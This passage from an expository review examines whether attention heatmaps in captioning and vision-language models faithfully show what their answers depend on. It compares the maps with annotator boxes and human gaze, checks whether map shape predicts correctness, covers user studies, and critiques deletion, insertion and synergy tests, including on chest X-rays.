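For the first row, the researchers made the network write the human captions word by word, so that every phrase had a box. Its attention was only slightly better than uniform attention. For the other rows, the network wrote its own captions, and the researchers scored about 900 phrases that also appeared in a human caption of the same image. These phrases mostly name objects the network had recognized, which may be why its attention was better placed.

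Even then, three quarters of the weight for small objects fell outside the box. Some of this weight may still reflect the object, because the receptive fields of this network's cells extend far beyond their squares. However, scoring a phrase by its best word favours learned weights over uniform ones, which score the same for every word. Averaging over the words instead did not change the researchers' main conclusion.

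They also sorted the test images into three equal groups by attention correctness. Captions in the high, middle and low groups had BLEU-4 scores of 28.1, 26.1 and 25.4, which they take as evidence that better attention goes with better captions. Object size could also explain the difference, because large objects score high on attention correctness almost automatically, and a photograph filled by one large object may be easier to describe. Training the attention on boxes is a better test, and it raised BLEU-4 on Flickr30k from 20.1 to 21.0. The gain is modest, and the boxes also taught the network which words go with which objects.

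Agreement with boxes, whether drawn by paid annotators or by radiologists, is still only evidence that a map is plausible.

### Resemblance to human gaze

Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016), in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, tested whether networks that answer questions about photographs attend to the same regions as people. They showed people a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to rub with the mouse to sharpen only the parts someone else would need to answer the question. The sharpened regions were good evidence for the answer, since a second group who saw only the partly sharpened images answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw the originals.

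They then reduced all maps to a 14 × 14 grid and computed the rank correlation between the human maps and the others. They repeated the comparison without the human maps that correlated positively with a central spot, because people tend to mark the middle of a picture.

| Map compared with the human maps | All human maps | Central ones removed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked attention network | 0.249 | 0.038 |
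| Hierarchical co-attention network | 0.264 | 0.114 |
| Saliency model that ignores the question | 0.497 | −0.063 |
| Spot in the centre of every image | 0.458 | |
| Another person | 0.623 | |

The saliency model, which predicts where people look when they view a picture freely, matched the human maps much better than either attention network did. So did a fixed spot at the centre of every image. When the human maps that focus on the centre were removed, attention did better than saliency, but its agreement with people was very low. This control is harsh because the remaining human maps all avoid the centre, so any weight a network puts there lowers its score.

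A mouse is also an imperfect substitute for an eye tracker. In *VQA-MHUG*, Sood, Kögel and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 49 people as they read questions about images and looked at the images to answer them. The gaze maps of different people had a rank correlation of 0.769 with each other, but only 0.612 with the mouse maps of Das and colleagues. In all five networks the study tested, a right answer was more likely when the network's attention to the words of the question resembled human reading, which a heatmap over the image cannot show.

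In *Human Attention in Image Captioning*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of five people as they described 1,000 photographs aloud. They compared the fixations with the soft attention of Xu and colleagues' design, averaged over each caption. A saliency model again predicted human gaze better than attention did, even though the people were describing the pictures. Across images, the similarity between attention and gaze correlated at 0.01 with the quality of the network's caption. The correlation was −0.05 when they compared the sequence of attended places instead.

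One reason may be that where people look only loosely predicts what they say. They had looked at 96% of the objects they described, but they described only 44% of the objects they had looked at. A network that copied human gaze perfectly would still have to select which objects to mention.

Current models' attention can resemble people's much more closely. In *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), attention maps from Gemma, Google's open model, correlated at 0.70 with the fixations of people searching for the same object, but only at 0.16 with those of people viewing the picture freely. According to the paper, the first figure could simply reflect the model's ability to locate objects. If people and the model both find the object, their maps will agree regardless of what either does with that information.

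Training at scale does not guarantee human-like attention either. Christian and colleagues compared their small captioning networks with two vision-language models. Molmo 7B-D matched human gaze about as well as the best of the small networks, while Qwen3.5 9B matched it much less well. A map of people's general tendency to look at the centre of an image also predicted gaze well, as it had a decade earlier.

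Some researchers train models to attend to what people look at. *Gaze-VLM* (2025), which works with first-person video, measured how many of the ten patches with the most attention in the final layer fell where people looked. Training on gaze raised the share from 42% to 68%. The paper attributes the model's better task performance to this increase, but the training may have changed much more than the final layer's attention map, so the increase alone doesn't show that it caused the improvement.

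### Sharp maps and correct answers

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer is more likely to be right when its attention map is concentrated in one place. They used three open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B, and averaged the attention over all heads and answer tokens to get one map per layer. They computed each map's entropy, which is low when the weight is concentrated, and counted the separate clusters among its brightest patches.

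On 3,090 questions about object existence, counting, spatial relations and general reasoning, the number of extra clusters had a correlation of 0.001 with whether the answer was correct. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.034 to 0.036, so even at the upper end, the number of extra clusters would account for about 0.1% of the variance in correctness. Entropy had a correlation of −0.012 with correctness.

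These measures describe the shape of a map but don't measure its location, so a single tight cluster on an empty wall gets the same score as one on the right object. Some sharp maps may also just reflect attention sinks. The result is good evidence against trusting a map just because it looks focused, but it doesn't show whether attention on the relevant object predicts a right answer.

Mann and colleagues also compared how well several signals separate right answers from wrong ones on POPE, again by AUC, where chance is 0.5.

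| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier trained on the attention maps | 0.725 | | |
| Classifier trained on one hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

The hidden state in the last row is the model's internal vector at a layer the researchers chose using separate validation data. For LLaVA, it predicts errors far better than attention does, with a score of 0.956, but hidden states do not always do this well. PaliGemma's hidden state reached only 0.738, and another linear classifier, trained on LLaVA's final hidden state, reached 0.620. Across four benchmarks and three models, the hidden-state classifier beat the model's own confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons.

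The classifier with an AUC of 0.725 received the complete maps from all 32 layers, so the maps contain some information about correctness that their shape doesn't capture. But it received neither the image nor the question. It could learn that certain attention patterns tend to go with errors, but it couldn't determine whether the bright patches covered the chair the question was about. The hidden state, in contrast, can combine information about the image, the question and the answer, so the gap between 0.725 and 0.956 partly reflects how much information each classifier received.

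In another test, they masked the 30% of patches with the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma, so those patches mattered for at least some answers. They conclude that attention is necessary for extracting features but doesn't indicate whether the model will interpret them correctly. They report no figure for masking a random 30% of patches, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss came from hiding the most attended ones.

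*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations on the same 3,090 questions. The two papers come from one project, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

### Finding the evidence and using it

*Seeing but Not Believing* compared the model's attention with boxes that people had drawn around the part of the image that holds the answer. The questions were about documents, receipts, infographics and photographs containing text. In deep layers, patches inside the boxes received much more attention on average than patches outside, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

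How well attention located the evidence depended on which layers the researchers used. They used 100 examples to find the 10% of layers whose attention best matched the boxes, then removed isolated bright patches and smoothed the map. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a patch inside a box ranked above one outside in 85.2% of pairs, versus 68.5% when they averaged all layers.

They then used this map to help the model. They darkened each pixel according to its score e, which runs from 0 to 1:

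new brightness = (0.5 + 0.5e) × old brightness

A pixel with the highest score keeps its full brightness, and one with a score of zero loses half. The model then answers the question again from the altered image. The next table gives the share of answers that exactly matched the reference, averaged over four datasets.

| Model | Original image | Evidence highlighted | Source of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
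| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 38.5% | 49.6% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 49.4% | 54.1% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.4% | 78.4% | Own attention |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 69.3% | 75.8% | Own attention |
| Gemma3-4B | 56.6% | 61.2% | Own attention |
| Gemma3-27B | 69.3% | 75.3% | Own attention |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3% | 83.2% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 79.3% | 82.9% | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |

The average gain was 5.67 points. Extracting attention from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL models took too much memory, so the researchers gave those models maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B instead. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, therefore can't show that LLaVA's own attention was on the evidence. The four models that used their own maps still gained about 5.5 points on average.

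The researchers also changed the instructions. With the highlighted image, they told the model to answer only with words from the picture, especially from the highlighted region. This alone could increase exact matches on questions whose answer is printed in the image. As a control, they asked models to focus on the most relevant visual evidence in the original image. This hardly changed the scores, but the control instruction didn't tell models to copy words. Some of the 5.67 points may therefore come from the wording of the instructions.

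I still find the main conclusion convincing. Darkening the background adds no detail to the evidence, so where it corrected an answer, the original image already contained enough detail. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made about a fifth fewer errors with the background darkened. The remaining errors may include cases where attention missed the evidence, the model misread it, or the model read it correctly and still gave the wrong answer.

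The two studies are compatible, because a model has to find the evidence and then interpret it, and a heatmap can at best show the first step. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and its attention falls on the evidence for 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

| Attention | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the evidence | 63 | 24 | 72% |
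| Elsewhere | 7 | 6 | 54% |
| All questions | 70 | 30 | 70% |

The model attends to the evidence 87% of the time, but a well-placed map should raise someone's confidence in the answer only from 70% to 72%. A misplaced map is more informative, though more than half of the answers that come with one are still right. The link between attending to the right region and answering correctly can be much stronger when finding the region is most of the task, as on the strips of panels that Gandikota and colleagues used.

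Mann and colleagues give examples of models that attended to the right region but answered wrongly. For a photograph of three baseball players, LLaVA's attention formed three separate clusters, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. PaliGemma attended sharply to a dog and answered that it had no collar, although it had one. A map that is bright over the whole dog can't show whether the model found the collar. In a sample of 100 wrong answers from LLaVA, about 15% had a single tight cluster on the relevant object. Among right answers, about 22% had scattered attention, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was raining.

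Part of the second step happens in the transformer's feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, process each token's vector separately and have no attention weights to draw. Mann and colleagues converted the internal vectors at each layer into logits to see when the correct answer began to score higher than the alternatives. At the layer where right and wrong answers separated most, feed-forward layers accounted for 48% to 82% of the growth in the correct answer's lead, depending on the model. Attention may bring in the information about the players, but much of the computation that turns it into a number happens in the feed-forward layers.

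*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the same two kinds of failure in models that compare nearly identical pictures. In one example, the model's attention misses the region that differs, and the model guesses. In another, attention covers the right region, but the text describes the change incorrectly. An attention map separates these two cases, which helps in deciding whether to improve the model's perception or its reasoning. The paper illustrates the failures with individual maps and doesn't count how often each occurs.

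### Whether heatmaps help people judge a model

A heatmap that predicts correctness poorly by itself could still help a person who also sees the image, the question and the answer. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether heatmaps help people predict when a model will be right. They randomly divided 180 people without a technical background into nine groups and showed them images of birds with a neural network's predictions. Eight groups also saw explanations, a different kind for each group. Afterwards, everyone judged which images the network would classify correctly.

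The five groups that saw heatmaps did not make significantly better judgments than the group that saw no explanation. People did better when the explanation named the concepts that mattered, such as stripes, or showed what change to the image would make the network give a different answer. They rated the usefulness of heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the three other kinds of explanation.

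The title is stronger than the experiment can support, because none of the heatmaps showed soft attention weights. They came from Grad-CAM, relevance propagation and three other methods that estimate which pixels mattered to VGG-16, a classifier without an attention mechanism. Akula and Zhu call the output of all five methods "attention maps". With about 20 people per group, the study could also have missed a small benefit.

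The result is still relevant to attention maps, which also show people a bright region without indicating how the model interpreted it. In a further test, Akula and Zhu showed people explanations of predictions from three networks of different quality that had all classified the same images correctly. Heatmaps didn't help people tell which network was more reliable. This is a difficult test for any heatmap, because a weak network and a strong one can both highlight the bird.

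## Whether the output changes when the highlighted region is removed

A heatmap may be faithful even if it does little to help people judge a model. The most direct way to check faithfulness is to hide the highlighted region and run the model again. If the output depended on that region, it should change more often than it does after hiding another region of the same size.

Unlike changing the attention weights, hiding pixels removes information before the encoder can copy it into other cells. But hiding the square under a bright cell leaves in place any information the cell took in from outside that square.

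### How a deletion test works

The version in *AnswerMap* has five steps:

1. Ask the model a question about the full image, and keep only the questions it answers correctly.
2. Divide the image into 8 × 8 cells and rank them by their value on the map.
3. Paint the 8 highest cells grey, which hides 12.5% of the image.
4. Ask the question again and record whether the answer changes.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with 8 random cells.

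The last step is a control that places the same grey mask elsewhere in the image. Hiding an eighth of an image will change some answers wherever the mask falls, so the result for the highlighted region means little without this comparison. The masking test by Mann and colleagues lacked this control.

*A matter of attitude* (2023) points out that nobody can delete a pixel, only change its value, and that the choice of new value introduces biases. Filling a region with black, for example, leaves its black pixels unchanged. Researchers therefore repeat the test using blur or software that fills in a plausible background.

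For a caption or a long answer, counting changed answers is too crude. Gong and colleagues instead measure L, the average log-likelihood the model gives to its own original text, and rescale it:

score = 100 × (L after deletion − L for a blank image) / (L for the full image − L for a blank image)

A score of 100 means the deletion had no effect, and 0 means it did as much damage as removing the whole image.

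The insertion test reverses the deletion test by starting from a blank or blurred image and adding the highest-ranked pixels first, to see how soon the original output becomes likely again. *DEX-AR* (2026) applies both tests to generated text, measuring the effect with perplexity. Researchers often repeat a test for many region sizes and report the area under the resulting curve. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) warns that such curves can't be compared directly across models whose probabilities are calibrated differently, so the tests are better suited to comparing several maps of one model.

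### Photographs

*AnswerMap* proposes a map that uses none of the model's internal weights. It cuts the image into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model one band at a time, and asks whether what the query describes is there. If pᵢ is the probability of "yes" for row i and qⱼ the probability for column j, the value of the cell where they cross is

Mᵢⱼ = pᵢ qⱼ.

The band method takes 16 queries, while occlusion, an older method that hides one cell at a time and measures the effect on the answer, takes 65 on the same grid. A band gets a high score if it is enough by itself to produce the answer, whereas a cell gets a high occlusion score only if the rest of the image can't replace it. A weakness of the band method is that when an image contains two separate matching objects, it also highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

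The table shows how often deletion changed Qwen3-VL-4B's correct answers. TextVQA questions are about text in photographs, and GQA questions are about objects and their relations.

| Region deleted | TextVQA, grey | TextVQA, blur | GQA, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 54.0% | 22.4% |
| Occlusion | 48.8% | 49.0% | 18.2% |
| Attention combined with gradients | 36.8% | 36.5% | 17.1% |
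| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 19.3% | 3.0% |
| Attention, last layer | 18.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 9.5% | 3.4% |
| Random cells | 8.2% | 8.7% | 4.5% |
| Random cells outside every map's region | 3.3% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

On TextVQA, deleting the region highlighted by the best attention layer changed answers more than twice as often as deleting random cells, so the weights contain some information about what the answer depended on. But the regions highlighted by other maps of the same model mattered far more. On GQA, no attention map did better than random cells. The "best" layer was the one whose attention agreed most with where the model points on another dataset, so another layer might do better on deletion.

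The shape of the deleted region could favour AnswerMap. AnswerMap's top cells share rows and columns, so they tend to form a block that hides a whole word, while eight scattered cells might leave the word legible. Shape can't explain most of the gap, because occlusion scores each cell separately and did almost as well.

Deletion can also help explain a wrong answer. On POPE, the model answered "yes" 223 times about objects that weren't in the picture. Deleting the region that AnswerMap highlighted changed 69.5% of these answers, while deleting a random region changed 11.2%. The highlighted region presumably contained something the model mistook for the object.

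Gong and colleagues deleted pixels from COCO photographs and measured how likely Qwen2.5-VL-3B still found its own captions. Lower scores are better.

| Map | 5% deleted | 15% deleted | 30% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 78.9 | 73.5 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 71.6 | 58.5 |
| Relevance propagation (AttnLRP) | 76.4 | 64.2 | 52.9 |
| Direct contribution to the logit | 71.0 | 59.5 | 50.3 |

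Maps that track contributions do better than raw weights, as Sun and colleagues found for older captioning networks. Rollout matches raw attention when 5% of the pixels are removed and does much better at 30%, so testing only one removal size can rank the methods misleadingly. The comparison has no random control, so we can't tell whether 84.4 is better than chance.

### Chest X-rays

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested whether the attention maps of medical models show what their answers depend on. The models answered yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether the heart is enlarged. Most of the tests used MedGemma-4B, an open medical model, in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned to answer consistently when someone rephrases the question. One version had only five layers tuned (targeted tuning), and the other had all 34 tuned (full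 tuning).

Instead of deleting one highlighted region, they hid each of the 256 patches in a 16 × 16 grid separately and recorded

δ = m(full image) − m(patch hidden),

where m is the margin by which the model favours its answer. The 256 values form a causal map, which is high where hiding a patch weakens the answer. They then computed the rank correlation ρ between this map and the attention map. The table also shows what share of each map lies inside the box that a radiologist drew around the finding.

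| Model | ρ | Attention inside the box | Causal map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 8.7% | 14.8% |
| MedGemma, targeted tuning | −0.050 | 8.5% | 14.7% |
| MedGemma, full tuning | −0.168 | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, on an 8 × 8 grid | −0.117 | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 6.6% | 0.5% |

For the MedGemma models, the patches that affected the answer were inside the box more often than the attention maps suggest. For Qwen3-VL, they were inside it less often than the maps suggest. A reader who trusted the maps would therefore underestimate how much MedGemma relies on the finding and overestimate how much Qwen3-VL does.

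LLaVA-RAD is the only model with a positive correlation, but it gives the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so hiding a patch changes almost nothing. A rank correlation ignores the size of the effects, so it can be positive even when they are all close to zero.

The negative correlations are reliably below zero but very weak. Squaring the strongest, −0.168, gives about 0.03, so a reader can learn almost nothing from attention about which patches mattered. The sign isn't consistent either, since the three MedGemma models had correlations between +0.05 and +0.06 on a second set of X-rays.

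Hiding one patch at a time can also miss evidence. An enlarged heart covers many patches, and if the model can judge its size from any half of the outline, hiding a single patch will change the output little. A map that correctly highlighted the whole heart would then correlate poorly with the effects of hiding each patch. Integrated gradients, a standard method for measuring how inputs affect an output, also correlated negatively with the size of these effects, at −0.21 to −0.28. Either both kinds of map fail here or hiding single patches is a poor way to judge them.

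Sadanandan and Behzadan checked their other measures with two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays. On 643 images where radiologists had outlined the findings, no map from a vision-language model had more than 22% of its weight inside the outlines. The classifiers' maps fitted the true outlines significantly better than shuffled outlines on every measure, which suggests that the measures can detect a well-placed map.

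These controls provide limited evidence. One of the classifiers put about 21% of its map inside the outlines, so a figure near 22% doesn't by itself indicate failure. In an insertion test, one classifier's map scored 0.690 and a random map scored 0.666, a real but tiny difference. The classifiers were evaluated with the outlines and the insertion test, so their results don't show that a good map would do well on the patch-by-patch correlation.

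### Maps that pass the test

Zhu, Cheng and Zhao (2026) report a much better result for attention in *Decompose, Look, and Reason*. They added a small attention module, called a visual grounder, to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. When the model writes a sub-question that it needs to check against the image, the module attends to the image and inserts 32 vectors into the model's reasoning.

Masking the regions with the most attention from this module lowered the model's accuracy on the V* questions about details by 47.3 points, from 83.8% to 36.5%. Masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1 points.

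This is strong evidence that the module attends to regions the answers depend on. But V* is a favourable test because the relevant detail is often so small that a random mask will usually miss it, and any map that finds it will pass. Zhu and colleagues didn't mask the regions highlighted by the original model's attention, so the result doesn't show that the trained module is more faithful than that attention. The mask also hides the region from the rest of the model, so we can't tell from the drop in performance how much of the information passed through the module.

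Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026), in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*, aggregate attention over all heads and layers, without any training. They apply the maps to charts and other data visualizations and report that a deletion metric confirms the maps are faithful. An answer about a chart often depends on a few marks or labels, much as a TextVQA answer depends on a few words, and attention beat random cells on TextVQA as well. This may explain why their result differs from those on X-rays and GQA. A map can also pass a deletion test merely by beating chance, even when another map of the same model is far better.

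### When the text is enough

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) argue in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy* that deletion tests can give even a perfect map a poor score. In their example, the question is "Is there a tennis racket?" and the map is a hand-drawn box around the racket. Hiding the area inside the box hardly lowers the model's confidence, because the text makes "yes" likely anyway.

In the extreme case, where the text alone gives the model full confidence, deleting any part of the image has no effect, so even a perfect map gets the worst possible deletion score. In the insertion test, confidence is already at its maximum with a blank image, so every map, even a random one, gets a perfect score.

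Whether this is unfair to the map depends on what "perfect" means. A box around the racket correctly shows where the racket is, but if the model answered from the text alone, the box is only a plausible explanation of the answer, and the deletion test is right to reject it. The objection is stronger when the image contributed but the text would have been enough. Lan and colleagues found such cases, in which blacking out an object made "yes" less likely without changing the answer. Measuring the change in confidence, rather than whether the answer changes, catches some of them.

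Ky and colleagues propose a measure of joint use. They hide the highest-ranked image patches, the highest-ranked words of the question, and then both together. If f is the model's confidence in its answer, they compute

synergy = f(both hidden) − f(patches hidden) − f(words hidden) + f(nothing hidden).

The formula averages this over different amounts of hidden input, does a matching calculation for insertion, and averages the two results. The next table shows the formula's results in three idealized cases for a map that ranks the relevant patches and words first.

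| What the model needs | Nothing hidden | Patches hidden | Words hidden | Both hidden | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches and words | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Words only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A useless map, whose top patches and words have no effect, scores 0 in every case. When the text is enough, the perfect map scores the same as the useless one in the second row and lower in the third. The measure works as intended in the first row, where the model needs the image and the text together. Ky and colleagues chose benchmarks designed to discourage answers from text alone, which makes cases like the first row more common.

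Another remedy is to run the ordinary test on questions that need the image. *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (2025) does this with a filtered set drawn partly from MMStar, a benchmark that most models fail without the images.

Ky and colleagues argue that ordinary tests are unstable. They ranked nine explanation methods twice, once by deleting and inserting image patches and once by deleting and inserting words, and found almost no correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's τ = −0.06). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a method could be good at ranking patches and bad at ranking words, and because with only nine methods, even a τ of 0.50 on one benchmark wasn't statistically significant.

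On their own measure, attention-based methods came out ahead:

| Method | Average synergy | Adjusted lead over random |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.102 | 0.029 |
| Attention rollout | 0.101 | 0.028 |
| Rollout with gradients | 0.099 | 0.026 |
| Inputs multiplied by gradients | 0.090 | 0.017 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.084 | 0.011 |
| Random | 0.073 | 0 |

AttnLRP performed best, but it is relevance propagation adapted to transformers, so its success doesn't support reading raw attention weights. Rollout, which uses only the weights, is better evidence because it performed almost as well. However, its lead is small compared with a standard deviation of 0.14 between individual scores. The measure also depends on how well a method ranks the words, so some of rollout's lead may come from the text. On TextVQA, where only the ranking of image regions counted, rollout barely beat random cells.

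### Averaged and selected heads

Averaging over heads explains part of the disagreement, because attention sinks can occupy the highest-ranked cells of an averaged map, and deleting those cells changes the output little. If Qwen3-VL-4B has about four sinks per image, as the 8B model does, they could make up half of the eight cells that *AnswerMap* deletes. When Zhang and colleagues removed the sinks and gave uncertain models an enlarged crop of the most attended region, accuracy on detailed questions rose by 4.3 points on average, so the cleaned maps seem to identify useful regions.

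*Look Where You Say You're Looking* (2026) reports that attention in four vision-language models concentrates along the image border. Most findings in a chest X-ray are unlikely to be there, so this pattern could produce a weak negative correlation like the one in the X-ray study, though nobody has tested this explanation.

Selected heads might do better. In the example images in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026), a map of 20 selected heads keeps its weight on the object a phrase describes, while a map of all the other heads mostly does not. *AnswerMap* tried selected heads in its deletion test, and the cells they highlighted did no better than random cells. But it chose new heads for each image, which Kang and colleagues had already shown works much worse than choosing them in advance.

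The effect of blocking attention heads also depends on how the heads were chosen. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, used 12 methods to select sets of 100 heads from Qwen3-VL-8B, then blocked each set from attending to the image. For the two best sets, blocking lowered the probability of the right answer to a four-option question by about 0.12 more than it did with an unrelated image. For 250 random sets from the same layers, the average difference was close to zero.

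Both of the best sets of heads were selected by their attention at the words that name the object, such as "truck" in "Find the truck". Heads selected by their attention at the last token of the prompt, which is how Gandikota and Bau found their gaze heads, were no more necessary than random ones. An averaged map taken at the last token, such as the one Sadanandan and Behzadan compared with the radiologists' boxes, may therefore leave out the attention that matters most.

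Kadir and Sonntag also redirected each set of heads to a chosen image in a 2 × 2 grid. None of the 12 sets steered the answer better than its random controls. Individual random sets from the same layers scored from −0.34 to 0.84, so a single random set, which Gandikota and Bau used, is a weak control. The two studies used different pictures and questions, so these findings don't directly overturn the results on comic strips.

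Heads can't be the whole explanation, because the maps that Hutchinson and colleagues validated combine all of them.

### Training a model to need the region

Training could explain why Zhu and colleagues' map did so well. They trained their module to extract information that leads to the right answer. When an answer was right, they also rewarded the module for attending to the same places as another model. Without this reward, accuracy on V* fell only from 83.8% to 82.6%. They didn't repeat the masking test without it, so it is unclear how much the reward improved the map.

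*When Evidence Vanishes* (2026) shows more directly that training can make a model depend on a region. During training, the researchers hid the part of each medical image that held the evidence, so that the model would learn to rely on it. In testing, painting over the same part with a plausible background lowered the model's margin for the right answer by 0.42 more than it did for a comparison model. Painting over a shifted region of the same size and shape had almost no effect. The regions came from known masks instead of attention maps, but a map that located them would pass a deletion test on this model far more easily than on the comparison model.

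### Copies of the evidence inside the model

A deletion test removes the pixels before the model reads them, which also prevents the model from copying their information to later tokens, while blocking attention to the image leaves any existing copies in place. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped the gaze heads from reading the image just before the model named a letter, 88.2% of the answers stayed the same. The tokens between the question about a shape and the answer already contained information about the letter, which the model could still use.

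An attention map drawn at the answer token can miss the region the answer came from, because the model may have processed that region earlier. Deleting the bright area of the map would then change little, even though deleting the source region would change the answer. Blocking a set of heads can also have little effect even when those heads carry the right information, so the two kinds of test can disagree about the same model.

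### Images unlike any the model has seen

A photograph with grey squares is unlike the images a model saw in training, so an answer might change because the picture looks strange. The random control accounts for much of this effect, since random squares look just as strange. In *AnswerMap*, blur and grey also gave almost identical results.

On a chest X-ray, a grey square over a lung can look like a sign of disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan checked whether this mattered with CheXagent, a chest X-ray model. On one dataset, hiding the radiologist's box with grey reduced the model's margin by 0.57 more than hiding a random region did. With blur the difference was 0.69, so the grey squares didn't create the effect. On the other dataset the difference was close to zero. For MedGemma, none of the fills they tried made the correlation between attention and the causal map positive. The choice of fill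 is therefore the least likely source of the disagreement.

A partly hidden image can mislead a model, and removing random cells as a control doesn't correct for this. *AnswerMap* also removed the whole image to find out which questions the model could answer without it. Deleting the highlighted region changed 57.4% of the answers that needed the image, but it also changed 22.0% of those that didn't, compared with 2.4% for random cells. The model could guess this second group correctly from the question alone, but when only the relevant word was missing from the image, it may have answered with another word nearby.
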